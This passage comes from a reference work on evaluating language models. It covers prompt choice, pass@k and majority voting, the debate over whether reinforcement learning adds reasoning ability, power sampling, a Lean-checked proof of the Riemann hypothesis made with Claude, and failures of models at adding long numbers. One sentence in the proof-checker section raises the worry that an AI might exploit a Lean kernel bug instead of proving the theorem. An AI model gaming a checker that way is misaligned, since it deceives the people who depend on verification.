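The model scored higher with the reasoning its developers had trained it to produce and lower with the reasoning the prompt requested. An evaluator would be wrong to conclude from the lower score that reasoning doesn't help this model with clinical text.

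A prompt that helps one model can also fail to help a newer one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt for school mathematics problems. It told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and to avoid common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with this prompt and 93% with a plain request to think step by step. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the strict prompt, 96.36% with the plain request, and 94.00% with the question alone.

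According to Khan, the rules kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one of his examples, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean three times the age. The evidence for the reversal is weak. GPT-4o's advantage was four problems out of 100, Khan ran each test once, and one of the GPT-4o answers he presents as an error is correct. The result for GPT-5 is more reliable, with 79 errors against 48. Khan had written the rules after studying the mistakes of less capable models. His knowledge of the correct answers therefore shaped the prompt, which was designed to prevent mistakes that GPT-5 mostly no longer made.

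Prompt wording used to have a very large effect on scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which formats with the same meaning produced scores up to 76 percentage points apart. In another experiment, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored higher. A comparison of two models' capabilities can therefore depend on wording as much as a claim about a single model does.

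Some reasoning models' scores appear to vary much less with the prompt. Ku gave eight of these models the law school questions with a minimal prompt, a prompt that described an expert and prescribed a method, and one that demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help, although a bad one could still have lowered them. Two much smaller models, which scored around 60%, also showed no significant differences, but their results varied too much to rule out differences of a couple of points. The models still reasoned when told to give only a letter, because they reason before they reply. They now do by default some of what evaluators once had to prompt for, at least on multiple-choice questions of this sort.

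### What besides the score could pick the prompt

The best prompt varies with the task and the model, so "best" usually means the prompt that scored highest. An evaluator who doesn't want to define good conditions as those that produce correct answers needs another way to choose a prompt.

The simplest way to choose a prompt is to fix a rule in advance, such as always asking for written steps. Wu and colleagues did this, so they could not pick a prompt to suit their results. But the rule would have been a poor way to identify the conditions that reveal competence, because it picked the worse of two prompts for 82 of 95 models. Researchers had also adopted "think step by step" because it raised scores on other tasks, so the rule was not entirely independent of past scores. Fixing a rule protects against lucky selection, and the resulting score fairly measures what the model does under that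 rule, but that score gives no reason to believe that the model couldn't do better.

An evaluator could instead use the prompt that people will use in practice. A hospital choosing a model to summarize its records should test the candidates with the instructions its staff will actually give them. This choice of prompt doesn't depend on which answers are correct, unless the hospital tuned the prompt by its score. But the result measures performance rather than competence. If the hospital rewrites its instructions, the score may change even though the model hasn't, and the distinction between competence and performance was meant to allow for such changes.

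Lampinen gave models help similar to what the human participants had. This is a good principle for comparing models with people, and it exposed a real flaw in the earlier experiment, but it is less clear what equal treatment requires. Two example sentences are far less help than 540 rounds of feedback, but Chinchilla had also been trained on much more text than any psychology student has read. People take the law school test under a time limit, while Ku gave the models one question at a time. Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't ensure that both understand them equally well. Adjusting the help until they do requires a measure of understanding, and the obvious one is the test score itself. The principle also offers no guidance for comparing 95 models with each other.

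None of these alternatives identifies conditions under which a model cannot err, but a claim about task success doesn't require such conditions. Saying that a model can answer a certain kind of question with some prompt means that such a prompt exists. Using an answer key to search for it isn't circular, provided that the evaluator tests the winning prompt on new questions and the prompt doesn't contain the answers or the method. A failed search proves much less, because an untried prompt might have worked.

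The score is a poor guide to which rule a model follows, even on new questions. If an evaluator keeps whichever prompt makes the model's outputs agree most closely with addition, the evaluator has used addition to select the evidence that the model adds. New sums from the same range can rule out luck, but they can't rule out a rule like quus, which matches addition within that range and differs outside it.

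## Many samples, decoding settings and an outside checker

When a program samples a language model's tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. An evaluator can ask a question hundreds of times and keep the best answer, which raises the chance of success without changing the prompt or the weights. How much we can learn about the model this way depends on who or what picks the best answer.

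### At least one right answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try. It gets k independent tries all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one correct answer, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that answers a problem correctly only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing at k = 256, meaning that at least one of 256 samples is correct. But repeated sampling also raises the score of random guessing. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time, yet at k = 1,024 it would pass about 64% of the time, or about 19 of a year's 30 problems on average.

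Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula above gives a figure that is too low on average. The usual estimator instead asks what share of all possible sets of k samples contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets of 5 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 78%. The cruder method gives 67%. The estimator based on C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value.

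A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions, so it depends on how a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose one model is right 5% of the time on problem A and 1% of the time on problem B, while another is right 60% of the time on A and never on B. The second model is far better at k = 1, with an average of 30% against 3%. At k = 256, the first averages 96% and the second only 50%.

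Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model, UNIFORM, shows what goes wrong when k has no limit. UNIFORM ignores its input and gives every token on its list the same probability. With a list of 100,000 tokens, it outputs any given one-token answer once in 100,000 tries on average, and with half a million tries it would pass more than 99% of the time. Their requirement of reliable success rules UNIFORM out, but pass@k can count it as competent, because enough random guesses will almost always include the right answer.

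Their test for whether a model is trying still excludes UNIFORM, but the evaluator has to apply it to output probabilities, because a randomly drawn output may change even when the question doesn't. UNIFORM fails the test because it is just as likely to output 57 when asked for 24 + 34 as when asked for 23 + 34. An evaluator can similarly check real models for guessing by also scoring each problem's samples against the answer to a different problem. A blind guesser would match both answers equally often. If a model's samples match the correct answer 1% of the time and the mismatched answer 0.1% of the time, most of its successes depend on the question.

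### Choosing an answer without the key

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer that only someone with the answer key could find. A student who gives 256 different answers to a homework problem, one of them right, hasn't solved it if they can't tell which one is right. Other methods pick one answer without the key. In majority voting, the evaluator takes the answer that appears most often. The evaluator can also take the output the model gave the highest probability, or have a separate program score the outputs and keep the highest-scoring one.

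Majority voting does nothing for the blind guesser. Each of the 1,000 answers is equally likely to win the vote, so the right one wins 0.1% of the time however many votes there are. Likelihood doesn't help UNIFORM either, since it gives all outputs of the same length the same probability. The table compares the guesser with two hypothetical models:

| System | One sample | Pass@1,024 | Majority of 1,024 |
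|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly among 1,000 answers | 0.1% | 64% | 0.1% |
| Right 1% of the time, with one wrong answer that appears 20% of the time | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Right 30% of the time, with no wrong answer above 10% | 30% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The third model gives the right answer more often than any other, so voting only removes noise. The second model gives one particular wrong answer most often, so adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. A majority can share a mistake, as in Boghossian's example of people who take a cow for a horse on a dark night.

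This difference matters for the circularity objection. Anyone can specify "the most frequent of 1,024 answers" without knowing which answer is correct, but "whichever of the 1,024 is correct" excludes error only by mentioning correctness. The second description is a whatever-it-takes condition of the kind Boghossian ruled out. Pass@k is still a legitimate measure of how often a right answer turns up, but it doesn't measure how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

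### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Pass@k was central to a 2025 dispute about how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming, and many researchers assumed that the models had learned new ways to reason.

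Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions of the same models on six benchmarks, from school problems to AIME. The models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models scored higher, in one comparison by nearly 30 points. But the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

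These results match the example of the two models with problems A and B above. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had also made them lose some others. On AIME 2024, the base models also solved almost every problem that their trained versions solved. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k they plotted. They took this as evidence that a model can gain new reasoning patterns from a stronger one.

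Decoding settings could have produced some of this effect. A model that always outputs its most probable token gives the same answer every time, so its pass@k never rises above its pass@1. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which can make extra samples less useful. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly at large k but remained below the base model's.

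Decoding settings also affect what counts as "already in the base model". At a temperature of 1, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so every solution is already there in a trivial sense. Yue and colleagues also used a setting called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, and drops the rest. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a top-p of 0.8 drops the third and rescales the others to two-thirds and one-third. Their experiments set top-p to 0.95, which makes many texts impossible to generate. They concede that with an astronomical number of samples even random tokens would yield a correct solution, but reply that base models succeed with 128 or 1,024 samples, which is practical for researchers to run. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the boundary of a model's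 ability depend on how many samples the evaluator can draw.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves because a high k makes lucky guesses more likely. Among school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 24. On AIME 2024, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out a seventh that was unclear. They also tested models on programming problems, where an answer has to pass a set of automatic tests and is very hard to guess. The trends were the same, although these starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

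In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k was the wrong measure. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is now the number of samples that meet both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks.

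The base model caught up by ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data had been collected. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model quickly found sound solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

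There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another model judge the reasoning. The judge had 8 billion weights, a quarter as many as the models it judged. It checked each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, a majority of checks, or all of them. They also checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. These are sensible precautions, but if the judge favored the style that reinforcement learning produces, repeating its checks would not correct that.

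Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose it does so 90% of the time, against 10% for unsound reasoning, and that a fifth of a model's solutions are sound. The average reward is then:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Their training method compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Sound solutions receive an average reward of 0.9 and unsound ones 0.1, so training makes the sound ones more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning. The argument is convincing where the assumption holds, and they acknowledge that it sometimes doesn't. But Yue and colleagues could accept all of it, because it describes how training makes sound solutions more probable once the model has produced some.

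The stricter measure makes it much harder to succeed by guessing. A blind guesser has one chance in 1,000 of hitting an AIME answer, but UNIFORM has one chance in 10²⁵⁰⁰ of writing a particular 500-token solution. The evaluator still needs an answer key, and now also relies on the judge's ability to recognize correct reasoning, which is less certain than the key.

### Sharpening the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Their method samples from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer y to a power α and rescales the results to add up to one:

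new probability of y ∝ P(y)^α

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains why this differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it is equally likely to continue in any of three ways, while after "B" it always continues in the same way. Each of the three "A" answers then has a probability of 0.2, and the single "B" answer has 0.4. At a temperature of 1/4, the program raises the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and starts with "A" about 84% of the time. With α = 4, it raises the probabilities of the four complete answers to the fourth power instead and chooses the "B" answer about 84% of the time. The power distribution favors a first step that leads to one highly probable answer, even if another first step is more probable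 on its own.

No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation method. The program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities, without using an answer key or outside judge. Karan and Du reported that a single answer produced this way was about as good as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

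If this held generally, it would be one of the best cases for calling an ability latent. The evaluator could specify the favorable conditions in a formula that doesn't refer to meaning or correctness, and the model would still do as well as one trained on correct answers. The conditions would not meet Boghossian's requirement that error be impossible, but they would still be good conditions, found without looking at the answer key.

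Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test and found a smaller benefit. They used α = 4, as Karan and Du had, and allowed every method the same maximum of 8,192 tokens. MATH-500 is a benchmark of 500 competition problems, easier than AIME. The scores are percentages correct for a single answer:

| Benchmark and base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
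|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 and had no consistent effect on AIME. It improved the score on AIME 2025, but always taking the most probable token gave about the same gain. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. A longer response limit or other settings might have given better results. So far, the claim that base models match trained ones without further training holds for some models and benchmarks but not in general.

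Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. On 120 AIME problems from four years, Qwen3-4B solved 10.0% before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem". When the experimenters made the base model begin with "Alright" and changed nothing else, it solved 13.2%, a gain about a third as large as the one from training. They had found the word by watching a model trained with an answer key, but they used the same word for all 120 problems, so it couldn't have revealed any answers. The base model must therefore have already been able to solve the additional problems.

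In another experiment, the base model wrote most of each response, but the program used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened for about 4% of tokens, and the combination solved 18.4% of the problems. In a typical response, that 4% was about 250 tokens, chosen for that particular problem by a model that had learned from correct answers. When the program instead used the base model's most probable token in such places, with the same opening word, the score was only 14.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the trained model's choices, so the 18.4% is a score for both models together and doesn't show that the base model had nearly all the ability and needed only a little help.

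Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@k at k = 1 and k = 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method has a teacher guide the model on problems at or beyond the limit of what it can solve, then consolidates what the model learned with reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that new reasoning patterns come from a teacher, and it shows that training that includes reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can do. Wen and colleagues cite two earlier training projects that reported new reasoning patterns or higher pass@k without such guidance. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so it may not apply to the largest commercial models.

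Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities if the model must usually succeed on a single try, but it often adds none, and sometimes removes some, if at least one correct solution in 1,024 tries is enough. The 1,024-try standard is useful to someone who can easily recognize a correct solution, and the single-try standard is useful to someone who can't.

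### Problems nobody had solved

A proof checker can verify a correct solution that nobody has seen before. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean is the checker most mathematicians use. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 proved theorems that new proofs can build on.

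In 2026, AI systems used Lean to prove results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

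No proof existed beforehand, and nobody knew for certain that the hypothesis was true, so nobody could have chosen the conditions for this success by looking up the answer. Luck doesn't explain it either. A guesser can hit a number between 0 and 999, but UNIFORM's chance of writing even a 100-token proof that the checker accepts is negligible. The checker also changes the meaning of pass@k. If it can pick out the one valid proof among a thousand attempts, the user gets the best of the thousand without needing an answer key.

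### What the checker takes for granted

A proof checker still relies on a standard of correctness, because it starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Someone could cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects equal once a proof has grouped them as equivalent.

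The checker also has to apply the rules of inference correctly. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls the many bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do this without being asked.

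One precaution is to use several checkers written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of something false. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes, and an unrelated checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes.

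The hardest part to automate is checking that the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone states this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is well-formed but false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A similar slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the checker would accept a proof of the easy one. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

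The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and Sutherland reproduces it in a single line. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other statements are harder to check. A recent computer-checked proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

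People only have to judge whether the formal statement means what was intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, they need to know what the zeta function is and what "every" covers, but not whether the hypothesis is true or how to prove it. Evaluators usually have to know the right answer to recognize it, but here they only have to understand the question. A checker therefore comes closer than any answer key to a standard that is independent of the answers it checks.

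A failed attempt to prove a conjecture shows much less than a successful one, because the conjecture may be false, it may be true but unprovable from the axioms, or the model may have needed more time. Published proofs also leave out the problems on which a system failed, so they don't provide a success rate. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success across many queries, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would be success on only one. It would show that the system proved that theorem, but a broader claim would need results on a list of problems fixed in advance.

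### Who proved it

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how the two divided the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a mathematical result, to November 16.

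The claim that Alpöge and Claude together can prove the Riemann hypothesis is as secure as a capability claim can be. Whether Claude could have done it alone is a separate question, because Alpöge supplied part of the method, as a complete recipe for multiplication does and "Think step by step" does not. Alpöge's part may have been small compared with the proof's 17 million lines, but a good choice of direction can save a great deal of work, so the proof's length doesn't settle who contributed most.

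How much credit the checker deserves depends on how Claude used it. If a model writes a complete proof and Lean then accepts it, Lean has only verified the model's work. If the model tries thousands of versions of each step and keeps those that Lean accepts, some of the reliability comes from Lean. The model may be wrong most of the time and still produce a flawless proof, so it is accurate to credit flawless reasoning to the model and Lean together, but misleading to credit it to the model alone.

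Harding and Sharadin suggest counting whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the system, and whatever varies as background conditions. If users will always run a model with Lean attached, the model with Lean is the system whose ability matters to them. By the same convention, Alpöge's guidance is a background condition, since few users will have a number theorist to guide the model. Evaluators can use the convention to decide how to describe the result, but not to work out how the model would do with a different guide or none.

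Before November 2026, an experiment could have tested how much Alpöge's suggestions helped by giving the same model the problem with and without them. The result would be much harder to interpret now because the proof is public, and a new model that proves the Riemann hypothesis unaided may have learned the proof in training. To separate the model's contribution from the mathematician's, evaluators will need to use open problems and record every hint.

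A proof can also be valid without giving anyone insight. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) notes that no human has read all the code, and quotes Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. Passing this test is no evidence either way about whether Claude can explain the proof to a mathematician, or about which of the proof's ideas would work on other problems.

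## Familiar inputs: addition and puzzles beyond the usual length

An evaluator can also define good conditions by the questions a model receives rather than by the prompt or the decoding. On this proposal, a model follows whichever rule fits its outputs on inputs like those in its training data, and its outputs on unfamiliar inputs don't count. A model trained on sums of numbers with up to six digits would be following the rule for addition if it added such numbers correctly, whatever it did with nine-digit numbers. The proposal resembles Dretske's idea that the optimal conditions for people using a word are the ones under which they learned it.

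This approach is attractive because an evaluator can describe familiar inputs without mentioning correct answers. "Both numbers have at most six digits" refers only to length, so a program that couldn't add could still sort familiar sums from unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who has the training data can also find the limit before testing, instead of searching for the range with the highest score. The description therefore meets Boghossian's requirement that the conditions contain no semantic terms, but not his other requirement that they exclude error.

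### Errors inside the range

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned open models on 50,000 additions each, with a different maximum length for different models. They then tested the models on new sums and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
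|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Every model made mistakes on sums of familiar length, which raises the *horse or cow* problem again. If a model's behavior in this range determined which rule it was following, Lucie-7B would be following a function that matches addition except on the 1.4% of sums where the model's answers differ, and none of those answers would be mistakes.

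The evaluator could try to shrink the range until the errors disappear. For instance, an evaluator might redefine familiar sums as those with at most six digits and no long runs of carrying, since such runs are rare. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten when the digits are random, so a carry passes through five given columns in a row only once in 100,000 sums. The new definition still doesn't mention correct answers, but the evaluator would probably have thought of it only after seeing which answers were wrong.

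### Functions that differ outside the range

Perfect accuracy inside the range would not settle whether a model can add, either. For *It Ain't That Bad* (2023), Xu, Pan and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 three-digit additions. They trained their own models because outsiders don't have the training data of a model like GPT-4 and so can't tell where its familiar range ends. The small models got almost all new three-digit sums right and every longer sum wrong.

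The wrong answers followed a pattern. For 1,349 + 2,705, a model output 1,054, which is 349 + 705. For all pairs of numbers below 10,000, the outputs matched this function:

f(a, b) = (a mod 1,000) + (b mod 1,000)

Here "a mod 1,000" is the remainder when a is divided by 1,000, which is its last three digits. Like quus, the function agrees with addition when both numbers are below a threshold and differs when either reaches it. The models had room for five digits per number, but the first two were always zeros during training, so ignoring them did not hurt a model's performance on the training data.

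If only familiar inputs count, these models follow both addition and f, because both fit their answers equally well. An evaluator can choose f by looking at longer sums, but that abandons the proposal. More training on familiar sums may not help either. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) gives a theorem about transformers that label each digit by its absolute position. With unlimited training on n-digit sums, such a model adds shorter numbers perfectly but fails on longer ones.

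Barman and colleagues interpret failures of this kind using Kripke's example of a woman who has done a finite list of sums. They compare a model's training data to that list. Testing the model on new sums, even longer ones, only adds a finite number of cases to the list. They correctly conclude that a benchmark score can't by itself establish that a model has acquired a rule.

Their second argument is less secure. They say that if a model had learned the rule for addition, its accuracy on longer numbers should stay high or decline gradually as limits of memory and precision took effect. They think a sudden collapse indicates that the model learned something tied to its training range, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's skeptic doesn't predict a collapse, and he would ask the same question about a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. The collapse is ordinary evidence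 about the model, and it could have more than one cause.

Models may fail on longer numbers because they have trouble lining up the digits. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about which column each digit belonged to, but nothing about carrying, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits beyond the usual length rose from 0 to 34.2%. They acknowledge that adding longer numbers requires both representing the numbers and applying the procedure, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two. Someone measuring knowledge of the addition procedure could call representing the numbers an auxiliary demand.

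### A rule supplied in the prompt

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put the rule for addition in the prompt. The model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits, and repeat this with the remaining digits. For 95 + 17, it would write 2 and carry 1, then write 1 and carry 1, and then put the remaining 1 in front to get 112. The model had to record every intermediate state as well as the sum. Longer numbers required more applications of the same rule.

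They tested 100 sums at each length. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with 5 digits to 39% with 35, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. The rule still helped Qwen3-32B with the longest numbers. Without it, the model scored only 26% at 35 digits when asked for just the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. The other models generally did worse with the rule than with the better of those two prompts.

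The recorded states show that Qwen3-32B seldom got its answers from the rule. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 for every digit of the result and its final state gave 100,000, but it still answered correctly with 96,460. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct set of states. (An appendix seems to contradict even this figure, since it reports no correct executions under more lenient scoring.) Over all lengths up to 50 digits, 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own final state. It removed the last digits almost perfectly, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

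When the prompt supplies a recipe, a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model followed it. The evaluator also has to check the steps, and even correct steps may not have produced the answer.

These results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, tested without tools and with Qwen's built-in reasoning turned off. They don't show how well a reasoning model, or a model that can run code, adds 35-digit numbers. It is also unknown which lengths appeared in the training data of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so their declines can't be compared with a known limit, as the fine-tuned models' declines can.

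Barman and colleagues also used word problems to test stating a rule separately from applying it. The models wrote a formula for each problem, then applied it to a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. For those 191, it gave 181 right answers with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with numbers of up to 13 digits. A correct formula is good evidence that the model identified the relationship in the problem, but not that it can apply the formula to numbers of any size.

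### Slips or another rule

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose a model follows one rule and makes a slip at each step with the same probability s, independently of earlier slips. If any slip spoils the answer, then:

accuracy with n digits = (1 − s)ⁿ

A slip rate of 2.65%, or about 2.7%, gives Qwen3-32B's 39% at 35 digits. The table compares the predictions of this formula with the scores:

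| Model and slip rate | 5 digits | 35 digits | 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, observed | 90% | 39% | 28% |
| Predicted with s = 2.65% | 87% | 39% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, observed | 82% | 0% | 0% (only 28 sums) |
| Predicted with s = 3.9% | 82% | 25% | 14% |

The formula fits Qwen3-32B well, even at 50 digits, where the score was not used to choose the slip rate. It does not fit Llama-3.1-70B, which got all 100 sums wrong. If its chance of success on each sum were 25%, as the formula predicts, that would almost never happen. These results do not show that Qwen3-32B follows the rule and sometimes slips, or that Llama-3.1-70B switches to something else when the numbers get long.

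Qwen3-32B's result digits were right in only 14.2% of the recorded steps, so its curve can't be explained by the model applying the supplied rule with a slip rate of 2.65%. The model may have been using another method of addition with about that error rate per digit. The good fit would then reflect a method the evaluator hadn't asked for and can't identify from the scores.

Llama-3.1-70B's steep fall doesn't require a change of rule either, because slips need not be independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up over a long input until they push the output to a wrong token. Accuracy then stays near 100% for short inputs and drops quickly later. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many ways the output can plausibly go wrong. When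 q is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If we set r so that accuracy is 82% at 5 digits, the formula gives about 3% at 35 digits, and the full version with q = 4 gives 0.2%. Slips in following a single rule could therefore explain the collapse, but this fit isn't evidence that they do, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit two scores.

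Raju and Netrapalli have much better evidence from their own tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which covered eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. A constant error rate per token fit the results badly, while their formula usually fit well. The main exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. When they made it work digit by digit, without using the word "addition", its scores fit the formula. They suggest that it had been using different algorithms for different lengths.

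The shape of a decline can thus give some evidence about whether a model sticks to one procedure. It doesn't identify the procedure, because plotting the curve requires choosing a target. Raju and Netrapalli define errors as departures from an "idealized" model that always gives the correct output, which is fine for a claim about task success. But Xu and colleagues' models fail on every four-digit sum if the target is addition and never fail if it is f, so the same outputs would produce either a collapsing curve or a flat line at 100%.

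The wrong answers themselves are more informative than their number. Random slips should leave most digits correct and produce different errors when the evaluator samples again. A different rule should produce the same error each time, and someone who has worked out the rule should be able to predict the errors on new sums, as Xu and colleagues could. If the model also makes slips, the evaluator can still compare its most frequent answer over many samples with the answer each candidate rule gives. This can favor f over addition without assuming that either is the target, but it can't test the endless alternatives nobody has thought of.

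### How models do arithmetic internally

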